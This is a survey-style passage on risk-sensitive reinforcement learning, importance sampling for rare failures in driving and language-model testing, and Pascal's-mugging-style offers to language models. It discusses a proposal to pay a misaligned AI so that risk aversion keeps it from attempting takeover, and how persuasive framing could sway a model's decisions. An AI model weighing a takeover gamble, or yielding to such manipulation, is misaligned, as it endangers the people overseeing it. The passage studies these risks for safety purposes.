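Language-model developers have reasons to favour either tail. *What should post-training optimize?* (2026) points out that training usually improves the average answer, but the usefulness of a system with best-of-n sampling depends on its best answers. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) uses exponential utility with a positive b to reinforce rare successes more strongly.

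*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) applies the same objective to a model that keeps learning while it works on a single problem, where only the best solution matters. Training becomes unstable if b is too large early on, but if b is too small later, the learning signal fades as the improvements get smaller.

*Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) describes how this method, TTT-Discover, chooses b. The method weights each answer in a group by exp(bR) and sets b so that the KL divergence between these weights and equal weights is ln 2. If one of 16 answers earns a reward and the others earn nothing, that answer gets about 49% of the weight whether its reward is 1 or 10^9, because b shrinks as the reward grows. The objective is risk-seeking, but the size of a rare reward cancels out, as it does in GRPO.

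Dhoot and colleagues train for a negative b. Their motive comes from Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs*, which argues that people could pay a misaligned AI to cooperate if it was risk-averse enough about resources to prefer a modest, reliable payment to a small chance of seizing far more. Forethought recommends exponential utility, which economists call constant absolute risk aversion.

Dhoot and colleagues wrote a short description of a risk-averse character, including the utility formula with b = -0.01 per dollar. They put this description in the prompt of one copy of a model and trained a second copy, without the description, to match the first copy's probabilities. This training does not use sampled returns. They tried it with two Qwen and two Gemma models, then tested the models on choices between gambles.

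One test question gives the model a bank balance of 70,000 dollars and two options:

- a 14% chance of losing it all and an 86% chance of gaining 28,000
- a 22% chance of losing it all and a 78% chance of gaining 890,000

The first option is correct under the target utility, even though its expected gain is about 14,000 dollars and the second's is about 679,000. The certainty equivalents are about -69,803 and -69,849 dollars, so both gambles are nearly as bad as losing everything for certain. The size of the gains hardly matters, and the agent picks the gamble with the smaller chance of losing everything. An agent this averse to losses is unlikely to gamble on a takeover, but it is very easy to threaten because, by the same formula, it would pay about 68,600 dollars to remove a one-in-a-million chance of losing 70,000.

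The training worked better on some models than on others. In tests that changed the format of the questions, the best versions of the two Qwen models chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on the original format. With the Gemma models, direct training was as good or better. The larger Gemma model learned to avoid risk but not how much risk to avoid. It was too cautious on every question close to the point of indifference.

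*RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) emphasises the lower tail to improve mathematical reasoning. The method groups questions into bundles of five and scores each bundle by the number of correct answers. It gives extra weight to the worst 20% of bundles and ignores differences among the best 20%. A model with 1.5 billion parameters trained this way averaged 46.65% on six difficult benchmarks, compared with 40.41% for GRPO. A version that instead favoured the best bundles improved faster at first but soon levelled off, and its answers became much less varied.

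RiskPO seems to have needed bundling to beat GRPO. On two easier benchmarks, it averaged 68.25% with bundles of five questions and 65.80% without bundling, compared with 66.55% for GRPO. A single question scores only 0 or 1, so a tail objective has few distinct scores to weight differently.

The exponential objective favours the best outcomes and RiskPO favours the worst, but both promote exploration by directing training towards problems the model has not mastered. They favour opposite tails because they use different distributions. The exponential objective compares answers to the same question, so its upper tail contains rare successes on hard questions. RiskPO compares bundles of different questions, so its lower tail contains the hard questions themselves.

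For safety, the lower tail is a model's most harmful answers. RA-RLHF (2024) trains a language model to maximise CVaR at one fixed level. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train one model for many levels by giving it alpha as an extra input. A second network learns the tail threshold for each prompt and level. They trained at levels from 0.1 to 0.9 and tested at levels in between. The table shows results for Pythia-70M, a very small model, on a safety task and on writing positive film reviews. Higher scores are better.

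| Model | Safety, worst 20% | Safety, worst 80% | Reviews, worst 20% | Reviews, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | -2.83 | -2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| RA-RLHF, alpha = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| RA-RLHF, alpha = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Liu and colleagues | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

Training with alpha = 0.9, which is close to training for the average, improved the reviews overall but seems to have made the worst fifth worse than before training. This decline is uncertain because the review scores varied by about 0.25 between training runs. The safety scores varied less and show more clearly that training for the average leaves bad answers in the tail.

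The worst 10% or 20% is still a large share of a model's answers. If a model gives a disastrous answer once in 100,000 attempts, that answer makes up only 0.01% of the worst tenth, and training that samples a few answers per prompt will seldom include it. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) raises this problem for methods that rely on a model's own samples, including those based on CVaR. Its method uses a learned sampler that produces low-reward answers more often, so the model has more of them to learn from.

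## Making rare events common during training

If an outcome almost never occurs, a designer can train the agent in a simulator that makes it occur more often, as CeSoR does with the guard in its maze. The underlying method, importance sampling, is much older than reinforcement learning. It samples rare events more often than they really happen, then gives each one less weight so that averages stay correct.

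### How the weights work

If an outcome has a true probability of p and the simulator gives it a probability of q, its weight is p/q. Suppose every safe trip on the shortcut takes 35 minutes, and a designer raises the chance of a collision from one in 100,000 to one in ten:

| Outcome | True probability | Simulated probability | Weight | Return | Weighted return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe trip | 0.99999 | 0.9 | 1.11 | -35 | -38.9 |
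| Collision | 0.00001 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | -2,000,035 | -200 |

The average weighted return is 0.9 × (-38.9) + 0.1 × (-200), or -55, which is the shortcut's true expected return. Estimating the collision's contribution to within 10% now takes about 900 simulated trips instead of ten million real ones.

The two weighted returns still differ, so the estimate depends on how many collisions the sample contains. If the designer raised the chance of a collision to 20/55, or about 36%, both outcomes would have a weighted return of -55 and a single trip would give the exact answer, but the designer would already need to know that answer to choose the probability.

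Too much oversampling makes the estimate worse. If 99% of simulated trips ended in a collision, each safe trip would count as -3,500 and each collision as about -20. The standard deviation of a weighted return would be about 350, compared with 48 when 10% of trips end in a collision.

Weights also multiply over a run. If a run includes 100 crossings, each with a one-in-ten chance of a simulated collision, only one simulated run in 37,600 has no collisions, and its weight is about 37,600. In reality, 99.9% of such runs have no collisions, so an estimate based on whole runs would depend mostly on runs that hardly ever appear in the simulation.

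### Adjusting the rate of rare events

Frank and colleagues combined importance sampling with TD learning. They split the environment's behaviour into normal and rare transitions:

P(s' | s, a) = (1 - ε)·f(s' | s, a) + ε·h(s' | s)

With probability 1 - ε, the next state s' comes from the usual distribution f, which depends on the agent's action a. With probability ε, a rare event occurs and the next state comes from h, whatever the agent does. The definition covers only rare events that greatly affect the value of some state.

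An earlier algorithm by Ahamed, Borkar and Juneja required the designer to know and control every transition probability. Frank and colleagues' algorithm needs only the true value of ε and a simulator that can replace it with another probability, q. To estimate the value of a fixed policy, it does the following:

1. It starts with q = 1/2 in every state.
2. After each step, it calculates the weight w, which is ε/q if a rare event occurred and (1 - ε)/(1 - q) if not.
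3. It updates the value estimate as in ordinary TD, but with the error w(r + gV(s')) - V(s).
4. It keeps running estimates of how much of the state's value comes from rare events (T) and how much from normal transitions (U).
5. It sets q to |T|/(|T| + |U|), within the limits δ and 1 - δ, where δ is a small number.

On the shortcut, T is -20 and U is -35, so q approaches the ideal 36%. In most tasks, rewards also vary for other reasons, and adjusting q can't remove that variance. Frank and colleagues prove that the value estimates converge to the correct values under standard conditions.

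The first test of the algorithm used randomly generated chains of ten ordinary states and one rare-event state. Each ordinary state led to seven others, and to the rare state with probability 0.001. An ordinary step earned a reward of about 1, and a visit to the rare state earned about 10,000, so rare events provided roughly 91% of the total reward.

The researchers averaged the results of 70 runs. For each step the new algorithm took, ordinary TD took 2,300, enough for a 90% chance of seeing at least one rare event. Even with this advantage, TD's estimates were less accurate. The new algorithm did almost as well as the one by Ahamed and colleagues, which controlled every transition.

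The other test was a telecommunications network linking ten North American cities. A fixed policy built nine links, the fewest that can connect ten cities, and added capacity to any link that reached 90% of its limit. With so few links, a single failure cut the network in two, and undelivered traffic brought large penalties.

Frank and colleagues give the daily probability of at least one failure as 0.00896, although their rate of about one failure per link every 1,460 days would make it about 0.006 for nine links. The algorithm raised this probability to 0.155, so that each link failed about every 54 days. A day with a failure then had a weight of about 0.06, and a normal day about 1.17. Each run simulated ten years. The algorithm's estimate settled quickly, while TD's varied widely and took much longer to reach the same value.

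This showed how costly the fragile network was but did not train an agent to build a better one. *FIRE* (Siew, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) adapted the rule to Q-learning so an agent could learn to prepare for failures. The agent chooses which nearby server should run a mobile user's software and whether to keep a backup elsewhere. Servers fail with probability 0.01 per step.

In a version with nine servers, a failure without a usable backup carried a penalty of 15,000. In one state, the agent learned values of about -15 for keeping a backup on a different server, -75 for having no backup, and -81 for keeping a backup on the same server, where it would fail along with the original.

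Ordinary Q-learning, which encountered failures at their natural rate, learned a nearly random policy. The agent trained with importance sampling spent more on storage but had a lower average cost. Failures occurred at a rate of 1%, so the ordinary agent presumably encountered many of them, and its problem was probably noisy learning rather than a lack of examples.

### Learning how to cause failures

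Many failures result from a series of small disturbances, so there is no single probability to raise. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained a second policy, the sampler, to choose the disturbances. An ideal sampler would cause a failure in every run and produce each kind of failure in its natural proportion. Because real failures are too rare to learn from at first, the algorithm starts by treating the worst runs in each batch as failures and gradually tightens the definition.

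One test of learned samplers used a controller that balanced a pendulum while random forces pushed it. The pendulum fell in about two runs in 100,000. With 50,000 ordinary runs, the estimated failure rate was wrong by about 100% on average, because only about one failure was expected. The best learned samplers reduced the error to about 10%.

When the forces could take any value, a single sampler tended to find only one of the two ways to fall, left or right, so its estimate was about half the true failure rate. With two samplers, each could specialise in one direction, and the average error fell from 51% to 10%. In early trials, the method failed when the sampler had to control many variables at once.

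In *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) simulated a more extreme case of the same problem, in which a car turned left across another vehicle's path and the natural probability of a crash was 1.7 in a million. Their sampler caused a crash in 75% of runs, and its estimate settled after about 1,000 runs. Ordinary sampling would need about 1.76 million runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash.

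A competing sampler caused crashes even more often, but its estimate of the natural crash rate was close to zero. Xu and colleagues suspect that it missed some of the ways to crash. Its estimates hardly varied across five repetitions, which shows that consistent estimates can still be inaccurate. Xu and colleagues' own estimates averaged about 2.8 in a million, with a standard deviation of 2.9. The average was the right order of magnitude, but the estimates were imprecise.

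### Dangerous traffic for self-driving cars

Testing a self-driving car in ordinary traffic can take hundreds of millions of miles because crashes are so rare. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) showed that making simulated traffic adversarial at selected moments, and keeping it normal otherwise, greatly reduces the distance needed without biasing the estimated crash rate.

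Two years later, Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to choose those moments. They discarded all data from moments with no immediate danger, which made up 99.3% of the steps in one experiment. PPO learned to cause crashes from the remaining data but made no progress when trained on the full data.

In the basic test, a simulated car drove 400 metres on a two-lane highway. Hostile traffic raised the crash rate from 1.58 × 10^-7 to 3.21 × 10^-3 per drive, so a crash had an average weight of about 0.00005. Estimating the natural crash rate to within 30% took about 91,000 drives instead of 190 million. On physical test tracks, where a real car responded to virtual traffic, the estimate took 156 drives at one site and 117 at another. Ordinary traffic would have required more than 20 million drives at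 each site.

When Feng and colleagues used the hostile traffic policy to collect its own training data, crashes became more frequent, but their estimate of the natural crash rate was too low. They avoided the underestimate by collecting the data with a separate, fixed policy.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*. From about 3,500 laps of a simulated town, they estimated a crash rate in natural traffic of one per 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate.

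The accuracy of these estimates depends on how realistic the simulated traffic is. Simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan police data. But the researchers adjusted the simulated drivers' error rates to match real crash statistics, which partly explains the close match (*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, 2026). The adjustment assumes that crashes increase in proportion to errors, which holds only for small changes, so the researchers repeated it several times.

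The tests also revealed faults the researchers hadn't known about. At a small roundabout, a slight intrusion by another vehicle could make the car plan a new path and then get stuck. Autoware's developers fixed this after Liu and colleagues reported it. Such a search can therefore discover unexpected combinations of events, provided the simulator includes the individual events. These tests could not have revealed a camera failure, because the researchers gave the software the exact positions of all other vehicles.

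Other recent methods also search for danger within a chosen range. Zhou (2025), in *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, built tests from recorded crashes in China and reached 84% of the safety-critical scenarios. The platform in *VP-AutoTest* (2025) makes surrounding vehicles more aggressive when the tested car performs well. This adjustment raised the frequency of hazardous events from 2.64% to 5.80%, a far smaller increase than Feng and colleagues achieved for crashes.

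These studies mainly test finished driving systems. Feng and colleagues suggest that the near misses they generated could also speed up training, but they leave this for later work.

### Finding a language model's rare bad answers

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* applies the idea directly to training. Its method, RePULSe, trains a second language model, called the proposal, to keep finding bad answers as the main model learns to avoid them. The proposal aims to produce each answer s with a probability proportional to

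π(s)·e^(-βr(s))

where π(s) is the main model's probability of giving the answer, r(s) is its reward and β is a positive number. This favours answers that score badly but that the main model might still give. RePULSe uses importance weights to correct for the proposal's errors in matching this distribution. It then makes the bad answers less likely, while a standard policy gradient continues to raise the average reward.

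RePULSe changes the objective itself by deliberately giving bad answers more influence than their natural frequency would, as a CVaR objective does. Frank and colleagues' algorithm samples rare events more often but weights them back down to their natural frequency, so it still estimates the original expected return.

In a small experiment, DistilGPT2 completed the phrase "This man is a" with at most two tokens (words or parts of words). The outputs were short enough for the researchers to calculate the exact probability of an offensive one. Standard methods reduced this probability quickly at first but then made little progress. RePULSe reduced it much further, with almost the same average reward.

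The researchers then trained models with 135 million and one billion parameters on 20,000 prompts, some of them designed to provoke bad answers. RePULSe needs samples from a second model as well as the main one, so for a fair comparison they gave the main model half as many updates as it received with the other methods. RePULSe still achieved a better balance between average reward and the frequency of bad answers, although for the smaller model it did so only where bad answers were already fairly rare. It also seemed to make the models harder to attack with optimised prompts, but that test used only ten prompts per setting.

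The paper is motivated by failures as rare as one in a million, but its tests could not measure rates that low. In the larger setting, each trained model gave only 10,000 test answers. The method may be harder to apply to a better model, because the proposal has little to learn from if bad answers are very rare at the start. When training was far from complete, competing methods with twice as many updates did much better.

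### What the designer has to know

To use importance sampling at the railway crossing, the designer has to think of trains, add them to the simulator and know how often they hit cars. If nobody thinks of trains, raising the frequency of every other danger won't teach the car to avoid the crossing.

More simulation can't correct an error in the assumed probability of a rare event. Suppose the designer believes that a collision happens once in a million trips when it actually happens once in 100,000. Every simulated collision then gets a tenth of its proper weight. With more simulation, the estimated value of the shortcut converges to -37 instead of -55, and the car chooses the shortcut over the highway.

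Frank and colleagues say that an agent could learn the rare event's true probability from data, but they expect this to be difficult in practice. Importance sampling therefore helps most when the probability is available from another source, such as accident records from thousands of similar crossings.

A language model's answers are easier to handle in this respect because the model can calculate the probability of any answer it might give. RePULSe therefore doesn't need anyone to supply the frequency of bad answers. It does need a reward model to identify bad answers, so it would not treat a harmful answer with a high score as bad.

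### When a supposed payoff takes over the simulation

Frank and colleagues' rule samples rare events in proportion to their share of the total value, so it responds to the size of a payoff as well as its probability. Suppose a task ends after one step and an ordinary outcome is worth 1. A designer believes that an event with a probability of 10^-9 would pay 10^12. Its expected contribution is 1,000, so the rule sets its simulated probability to

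1,000 / (1,000 + 1) ≈ 99.9%

Only about 1,000 of a million simulated steps would be ordinary, whereas an agent that learned from a million steps in the real environment would almost certainly never see the rare event.

A series of promises like those of Bostrom's mugger would gradually take up nearly all of the simulation's steps. An event whose expected contribution equals that of ordinary outcomes takes up half the steps. If each new promise then multiplies the payoff by 100 and divides the probability by 10, the event's share rises to 91%, then 99%, then 99.9%. Threats have the same effect because the rule uses absolute values.

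Rare events take up a smaller share of the simulated steps in a task that continues after the event, because each ordinary step also leads to later chances of the payoff. In the random chains, rare events provided about 91% of the reward, but by the same formula they would take up only about 27% of the steps.

Even when the designer's belief is correct, the rule can waste most of the simulation, because it is designed to estimate a policy's total value precisely rather than to find the best action. If the event gives a reward of 10^12 whatever the agent does, it doesn't affect which action is best, but it still takes up 99.9% of the steps.

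Setting the limit δ to 0.05 guarantees that at least 5% of the steps are ordinary. But δ limits only how often the event is sampled, because the weights restore the event's expected contribution to 1,000 at any sampling rate. If the agent can collect the payoff only by taking a certain action, it will learn to give up almost 1,000 units of ordinary value each time for a one-in-a-billion chance. More training won't correct a mistaken belief about the payoff, because the event does pay 10^12 in the simulator.

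## Offers described in words, and whether insensitivity protects or endangers

An agent that learns only from sampled returns does not respond to a payoff it has never received, however large. This seems to protect it from Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for money and promises or threatens something enormous. But a language model can read the stranger's offer, estimate the probability that it is genuine and multiply that by the payoff. Training on samples shapes the model's habits but doesn't prevent this calculation.

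A model can also estimate the probability of an event it has never experienced. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports an average estimate of 10.2%, with the middle 90% of models' estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%. These estimates must come from text and reasoning, since no training run contained such a catastrophe. A model's own estimates can also guide its choices. In an experiment in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models decided whether to accept contracts, and their decisions were roughly rational given their reported chances of success.

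### Bids in the St. Petersburg game

*Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 28 language models how much they would pay to play the St. Petersburg game, which has an infinite expected payoff. Each model answered 30 times at a temperature of 0.7, which controls how random the answers are, and the researchers took its median answer. An agent that maximised expected winnings would pay any price, but 26 of the 28 models gave finite bids, with a median of $10.

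By Feller's result, $10 is also about what a learner would typically think the game was worth after 1,000 plays. The models hadn't played it, though, and a small change to the rules showed that they were not simply ignoring rare prizes. In the new version, the game stopped after 20 tosses at most, and a player who got no heads won 2^20 dollars. Each of the 20 possible tosses adds one dollar to the expected payoff, and so does the run of 20 tails:

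20 × $1 + 2^-20 × $2^20 = $21

Huang and colleagues classed 26 of the 28 models as bidding $21. More than half of that amount comes from prizes of $2,048 or more, which a player wins once in 1,024 games on average. Two dollars come from outcomes with a probability of about one in a million each, so the models that bid the full $21 gave even these outcomes full weight.

The shorter game never pays more than the original, and it pays less whenever the first 20 tosses are all tails. Yet the two sets of results together imply that at least 11 models offered more for the shorter game. The most likely explanation is that these models calculated the answer when it was finite and otherwise gave a number that sounded reasonable.

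Huang and colleagues included only models that could work out that the original game's expected value was infinite. When they asked for the expected value before the bid, only five models made an infinite bid.

Mentioning a budget had a greater effect. In one version, the model had $10,000 and could play 100 times at a fixed price. Of the 28 models, 13 bid $100 a game, which would use up the whole budget over 100 games. That strategy would typically win back around $700, with less than a 3% chance of recovering the $10,000. In another version, the model had either $100 or $10,000 and could play once. Again, 13 models offered all or nearly all of their money.

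Huang and colleagues also compared three Qwen3 base models with versions tuned to follow instructions. At a temperature of 0, the tuned version bid less in 25 of 48 comparisons, the same in 18 and more in five. Bids at a mathematical limit, such as $21 or the whole budget, fell from 17 of 42 cases to eight. The effect was weaker at a temperature of 0.7, with 20 bids lower, 18 unchanged and ten higher. Tuning seems to have made these models somewhat more cautious, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because instruction tuning usually combines it with imitation of good answers.

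The money in all these tests was hypothetical. The models had to answer with a single number, and most had their reasoning mode switched off. Their training text probably also included discussions of the game, a 300-year-old puzzle that textbooks usually introduce by saying that people will pay very little to play. The $10 bids may therefore have been learned from that text and have nothing to do with reward.

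### Stated odds, past outcomes and wording

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, used less extreme gambles. They gave 20 models choices between pairs of gambles and compared the models' answers with those of an agent that maximises expected payoff. Among the leading models, those trained to reason gave answers that had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with the agent's, while the correlations for conversational models were below 0.5.

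Training in mathematical reasoning seemed to explain the difference. Ge and colleagues examined open models after each training stage and found no systematic effect from reinforcement learning. They suggest the difference may come from the earlier stage, in which models imitate worked examples. If so, reinforcement learning did not teach these models either to maximise expected payoff or to resist doing so.

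Other results also suggest that capable models follow expected value when they know the odds. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 took a gamble 99% of the time when it was worth more than the sure option and 3% of the time when it was worth less. For GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, the figures were 83% and 54%. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that larger models valued lotteries closer to the probability-weighted average of their values for the outcomes.

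The prompts in *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) instruct a model to estimate probabilities, calculate the expected value of each option and choose the highest. In one example, paying 50 for certain is better than a 20% chance of losing 300, which is an expected loss of 60. The same instructions would lead a model to pay Bostrom's mugger if it assigned a one-in-10-quadrillion chance to his keeping any promise, however large.

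Ge and colleagues also presented their gambles as lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs, so the models had to infer the odds. Every leading model then moved away from maximising expected payoff, and the conversational models moved much further than the reasoning models. Even a perfect reasoner would have trouble with rare outcomes in this format, since an outcome with a one-in-1,000 chance is missing from 90% of lists of 100.

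Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, had two small models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, choose 100 times between a sure 0 and a gamble. After each choice the models saw what both options had paid. They received the history of outcomes in two different formats, so each gamble had four sets of results:

| Gamble | Average payoff | Models choosing it | People choosing it |
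|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of +1, 10% chance of -10 | -0.1 | 74% to 90% | 71% |
| 90% chance of -1, 10% chance of +10 | +0.1 | 14% to 49% | 28% |

Both the models and the people acted as if the 10% outcome were rarer than it was. The models reacted strongly in the round after a rare outcome, but one round later they were almost entirely ignoring it again. No training took place here, so a language model can neglect rare events that are still in its context.

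The evidence on how models treat stated small probabilities is mixed. In a betting task from *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), all the models treated unlikely events as less likely than they were, more so than people did. But curves that Ge and colleagues fitted to their data suggest that most models slightly overweight small probabilities when the odds are explicit.

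Wording can matter as much as the odds. In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) asked five models to choose a sports team's tactics from three options with equal expected values. They chose the riskiest option 86% of the time when the team was behind and 1% when the scores were level. When Payne gave two of the models purely mathematical versions of the choices, the framing effect disappeared. A mugger with a good story might therefore do better than one who states only a payoff and a probability.

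Models also copy attitudes to risk from what they read. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, gave GPT-4o and Qwen scientific reports about loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. The stronger the loss aversion in the report, the more of it the models showed in their choices, even though the reports described it as a bias. A model might similarly refuse Pascal's mugger because it has read that the mugging is a trick, and then accept an equivalent offer that it doesn't recognise.

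These gambles involve modest sums and mostly ordinary probabilities, so they are weak evidence about muggings. The 20-toss game is more like a mugging, and nearly all the models counted its one-in-a-million prizes in full.

### Arguments that insensitivity protects

In an online discussion of Pascal's mugging, one commenter argued that ordinary reinforcement learning should cope with extraordinary claims, because agents that don't investigate them get exploited and learn to be more careful. This is plausible if false offers are common in training. Suppose a mugger demands five dollars in one run out of 100 and never keeps a promise. An agent that pays loses five dollars each time, so after a few losses it has good reason to refuse, without having to judge whether the mugger has magic powers.

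But if the agent never encounters muggings, training will not correct an agent that would pay. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, argues that even a very capable system can keep a weakness that rarely causes trouble in ordinary situations. One of the paper's examples is an agent that would give up any amount of resources to play the St. Petersburg game.

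Another participant in the online discussion asked whether an agent trained this way would also learn to pick up pennies in front of steamrollers, that is, to collect small, regular gains at a slight risk of ruin. On this view, paying the mugger is just an extreme case of giving up such gains to avoid the risk, and the difficulty is deciding where to draw the line.

The first commenter replied that the agent's utility function determines where the line falls. For an agent that learns from samples, the line also depends on chance. A car that happened never to meet a train in training will keep crossing the railway to save ten minutes, which is the behaviour the objection describes.

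Kaj Sotala offers a more principled reason to ignore tiny probabilities in *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*. Suppose someone offers to create 10^100 happy lives, and the probability that they can and will do it is 10^-21. A person who accepted one such deal every second for 60 years would make about 1.9 billion deals, and the chance that even one of them would be fulfilled is about two in a trillion. One justification for maximising expected value is that gains and losses average out over many similar choices, but in this case they almost certainly never would.

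Sotala therefore suggests ignoring any outcome that a person should expect to happen less than once in a lifetime. The table shows an example with 1,000 units of time and three actions, which take one, three and five units. Graham's number is far too large to write out.

| Action | Expected utility per try | Number of tries | Expected number of payoffs | Total under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
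| A | 2 | 1,000 | 333 | 2,000 |
| B | 10^(Graham's number) | 333 | 0.000000000003 | 0 |
| C | 20 | 200 | 2 | 4,000 |

The rule recommends C, even though B has by far the highest expected utility.

Sotala acknowledges that a threshold of one is probably too high, because it would mean not wearing a seat belt. Commenters on the post pointed out that if an unhealthy diet adds a one-in-a-million risk of each of a million diseases, a person who considers each disease separately will ignore them all, although the chance of getting at least one is 63%. They also objected that, with a sharp threshold, a disaster expected every 79.99 years could dominate the decisions of someone with an 80-year life, while the same person would ignore one expected every 80.01 years.

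Another commenter proposed an inverse lottery to exploit people who follow the rule. Each of 10,000 ticket holders receives a dollar, except one, who has to pay $20,000. A ticket loses about a dollar on average, but someone who takes only a few would ignore the chance of having to pay. The shortcut across the railway has the same structure.

In 2019, the philosopher Bradley Monton defended a similar rule: treat small probabilities as zero before maximising expected utility. Monton named it Nicolausian discounting after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed it in 1714 as a solution to the St. Petersburg paradox. If a player ignores every prize with a probability below one in 1,000, only the first nine prizes count and the game is worth $9. That is close to the models' median bid in the original game, but the 20-toss game would also be worth $9 under this rule, and nearly all the models bid $21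 for it.

A trained agent follows such a rule only roughly. Someone applying Monton's rule knows the probability and chooses to disregard it, whereas a learner disregards any outcome missing from its sample. Learners that sample the jackpot gamble equally often can therefore ignore the jackpot or greatly overvalue it, depending on whether they happened to draw it. If they applied Monton's rule, they would all make the same choice.

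### A hundred failures in a billion decisions

Sotala's rule depends on how many opportunities remain, but what a learner ignores depends on how many it has already had. These numbers can differ greatly for AI systems in wide use.

Suppose an action causes a serious failure with a probability of 10^-7 each time, and the agent takes it in 100,000 training runs. The chance that no failure occurs in training is

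(1 - 10^-7)^100,000 ≈ e^-0.01 ≈ 99%

If copies of the trained agent then take the action a billion times in use, the expected number of failures is

10^9 × 10^-7 = 100

Even with a perfect training record, the agent's developer couldn't rule out far more failures than this. After 100,000 runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability is about three in 100,000. At that rate, a billion decisions would produce about 30,000 failures.

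Whether 100 failures are acceptable depends on what the action gains. If it saves one minute each time, the total saving is a billion minutes, so the action is worthwhile only if each failure takes away less than ten million minutes, or about 19 years. A death would usually take away more than that. The agent can't make this comparison because it has learned about the minutes saved but not about the deaths.

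The copies also share one policy, so they all take the same risk. If the failures have a common trigger, such as an unusual date or a faulty map update, many copies could fail at once. The expected number of failures would still be 100, but a long period without any would be much less reassuring.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people query language models billions of times a day, so even very rare behaviours will occur. Their method uses importance sampling, drawing answers from a deliberately unsafe model. With 500 samples, it can estimate a probability of harm of around 10^-4 for a given query. At that probability, ordinary sampling would have only a 5% chance of finding at least one harmful answer in 500 attempts. A failure probability of 10^-7 is a thousand times smaller than 10^-4.

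The same arithmetic supports ignoring Sotala's offer of 10^100 lives. Over a billion decisions, the offer would be expected to come true 10^-12 times and the failure to happen 100 times. A rule of ignoring any outcome expected to happen less than once would therefore reject the offer and still guard against the failure, provided that the expected number was calculated over every decision by every copy.

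The rule gives a different answer if each owner applies it separately. Someone whose car takes the action 10,000 times should expect 0.001 failures and would ignore the risk. Sotala notes this ambiguity and asks whether the relevant lifetime is that of a person, a species or something else. For a trained policy, the natural choice is the total use of all its copies. But applying the rule still requires knowing the probability of failure, which cannot be determined from 100,000 safe runs.

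### Telling false offers from real dangers

In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek compares two offers, each made in return for pocket change. In the first, a shifty man promises to save a quadrillion people in another dimension by magic. In the second, a warlord who is withholding medicine from millions of children will release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days' time. Kaczmarek would refuse the first offer and accept the second even if both had the same expected value, and argues that probability alone can't separate them.

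Kaczmarek distinguishes between unlikely outcomes by how much of our understanding of the world would have to be wrong for them to happen. Snow in Los Angeles is very unlikely, but ordinary weather can produce it, whereas magic between dimensions would overturn what we know about nature. Kaczmarek therefore proposes that a rational agent may ignore outlandish outcomes, meaning those that can happen only if a theory the agent scarcely believes turns out to be true. If the agent thinks a theory of physics has a 50% chance of being correct, and the theory implies that a machine would destroy the world, that outcome is not outlandish and the agent should leave the machine off.

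This also limits what a mugger can gain by raising the stakes. An honest man with some money could pay ten times the wallet's contents, but he would need magic to keep a large enough promise. Kaczmarek concedes that it offers no protection against ordinary lies, since the warlord might keep the medicine even if it snows.

The test is only as reliable as the agent's model of the world. A collision at a railway crossing is ordinary to anyone who knows about trains, but a car whose model contains only roads and traffic would class it as outlandish. A language model's knowledge includes trains, but the probabilities it assigns to sentences are an unreliable guide to what is possible. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) found conditions in which every model tested did worse than chance at ranking possible events above impossible ones. The models gave a higher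 probability to a car getting a parking ticket from a brake, which is impossible, than from an explorer, which is merely odd. Asking a model directly whether something is possible might work better.

Real dangers also tend to leave evidence before the worst happens. If a failure has a probability of 10^-7 per run and near misses are 1,000 times as common, 100,000 training runs contain about ten near misses, enough to show that something is wrong. They help only if the agent can detect them and the designer scores them as bad. An empty promise normally comes with no such evidence, since nobody has received even a thousandth of the lives promised. A patient swindler can fake such evidence by paying out small sums first, as in many investment frauds.

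Pooling experience across copies of an agent helps with dangers that recur, but not if a single failure is already intolerable. If each decision has a 10^-7 probability of failure, there is a 95% chance of at least one failure in the copies' first 30 million decisions. Over a billion decisions, the copies would fail about 100 times if the policy stayed the same. A developer who collected reports from every copy could change the policy after the first few failures and prevent most of the rest.

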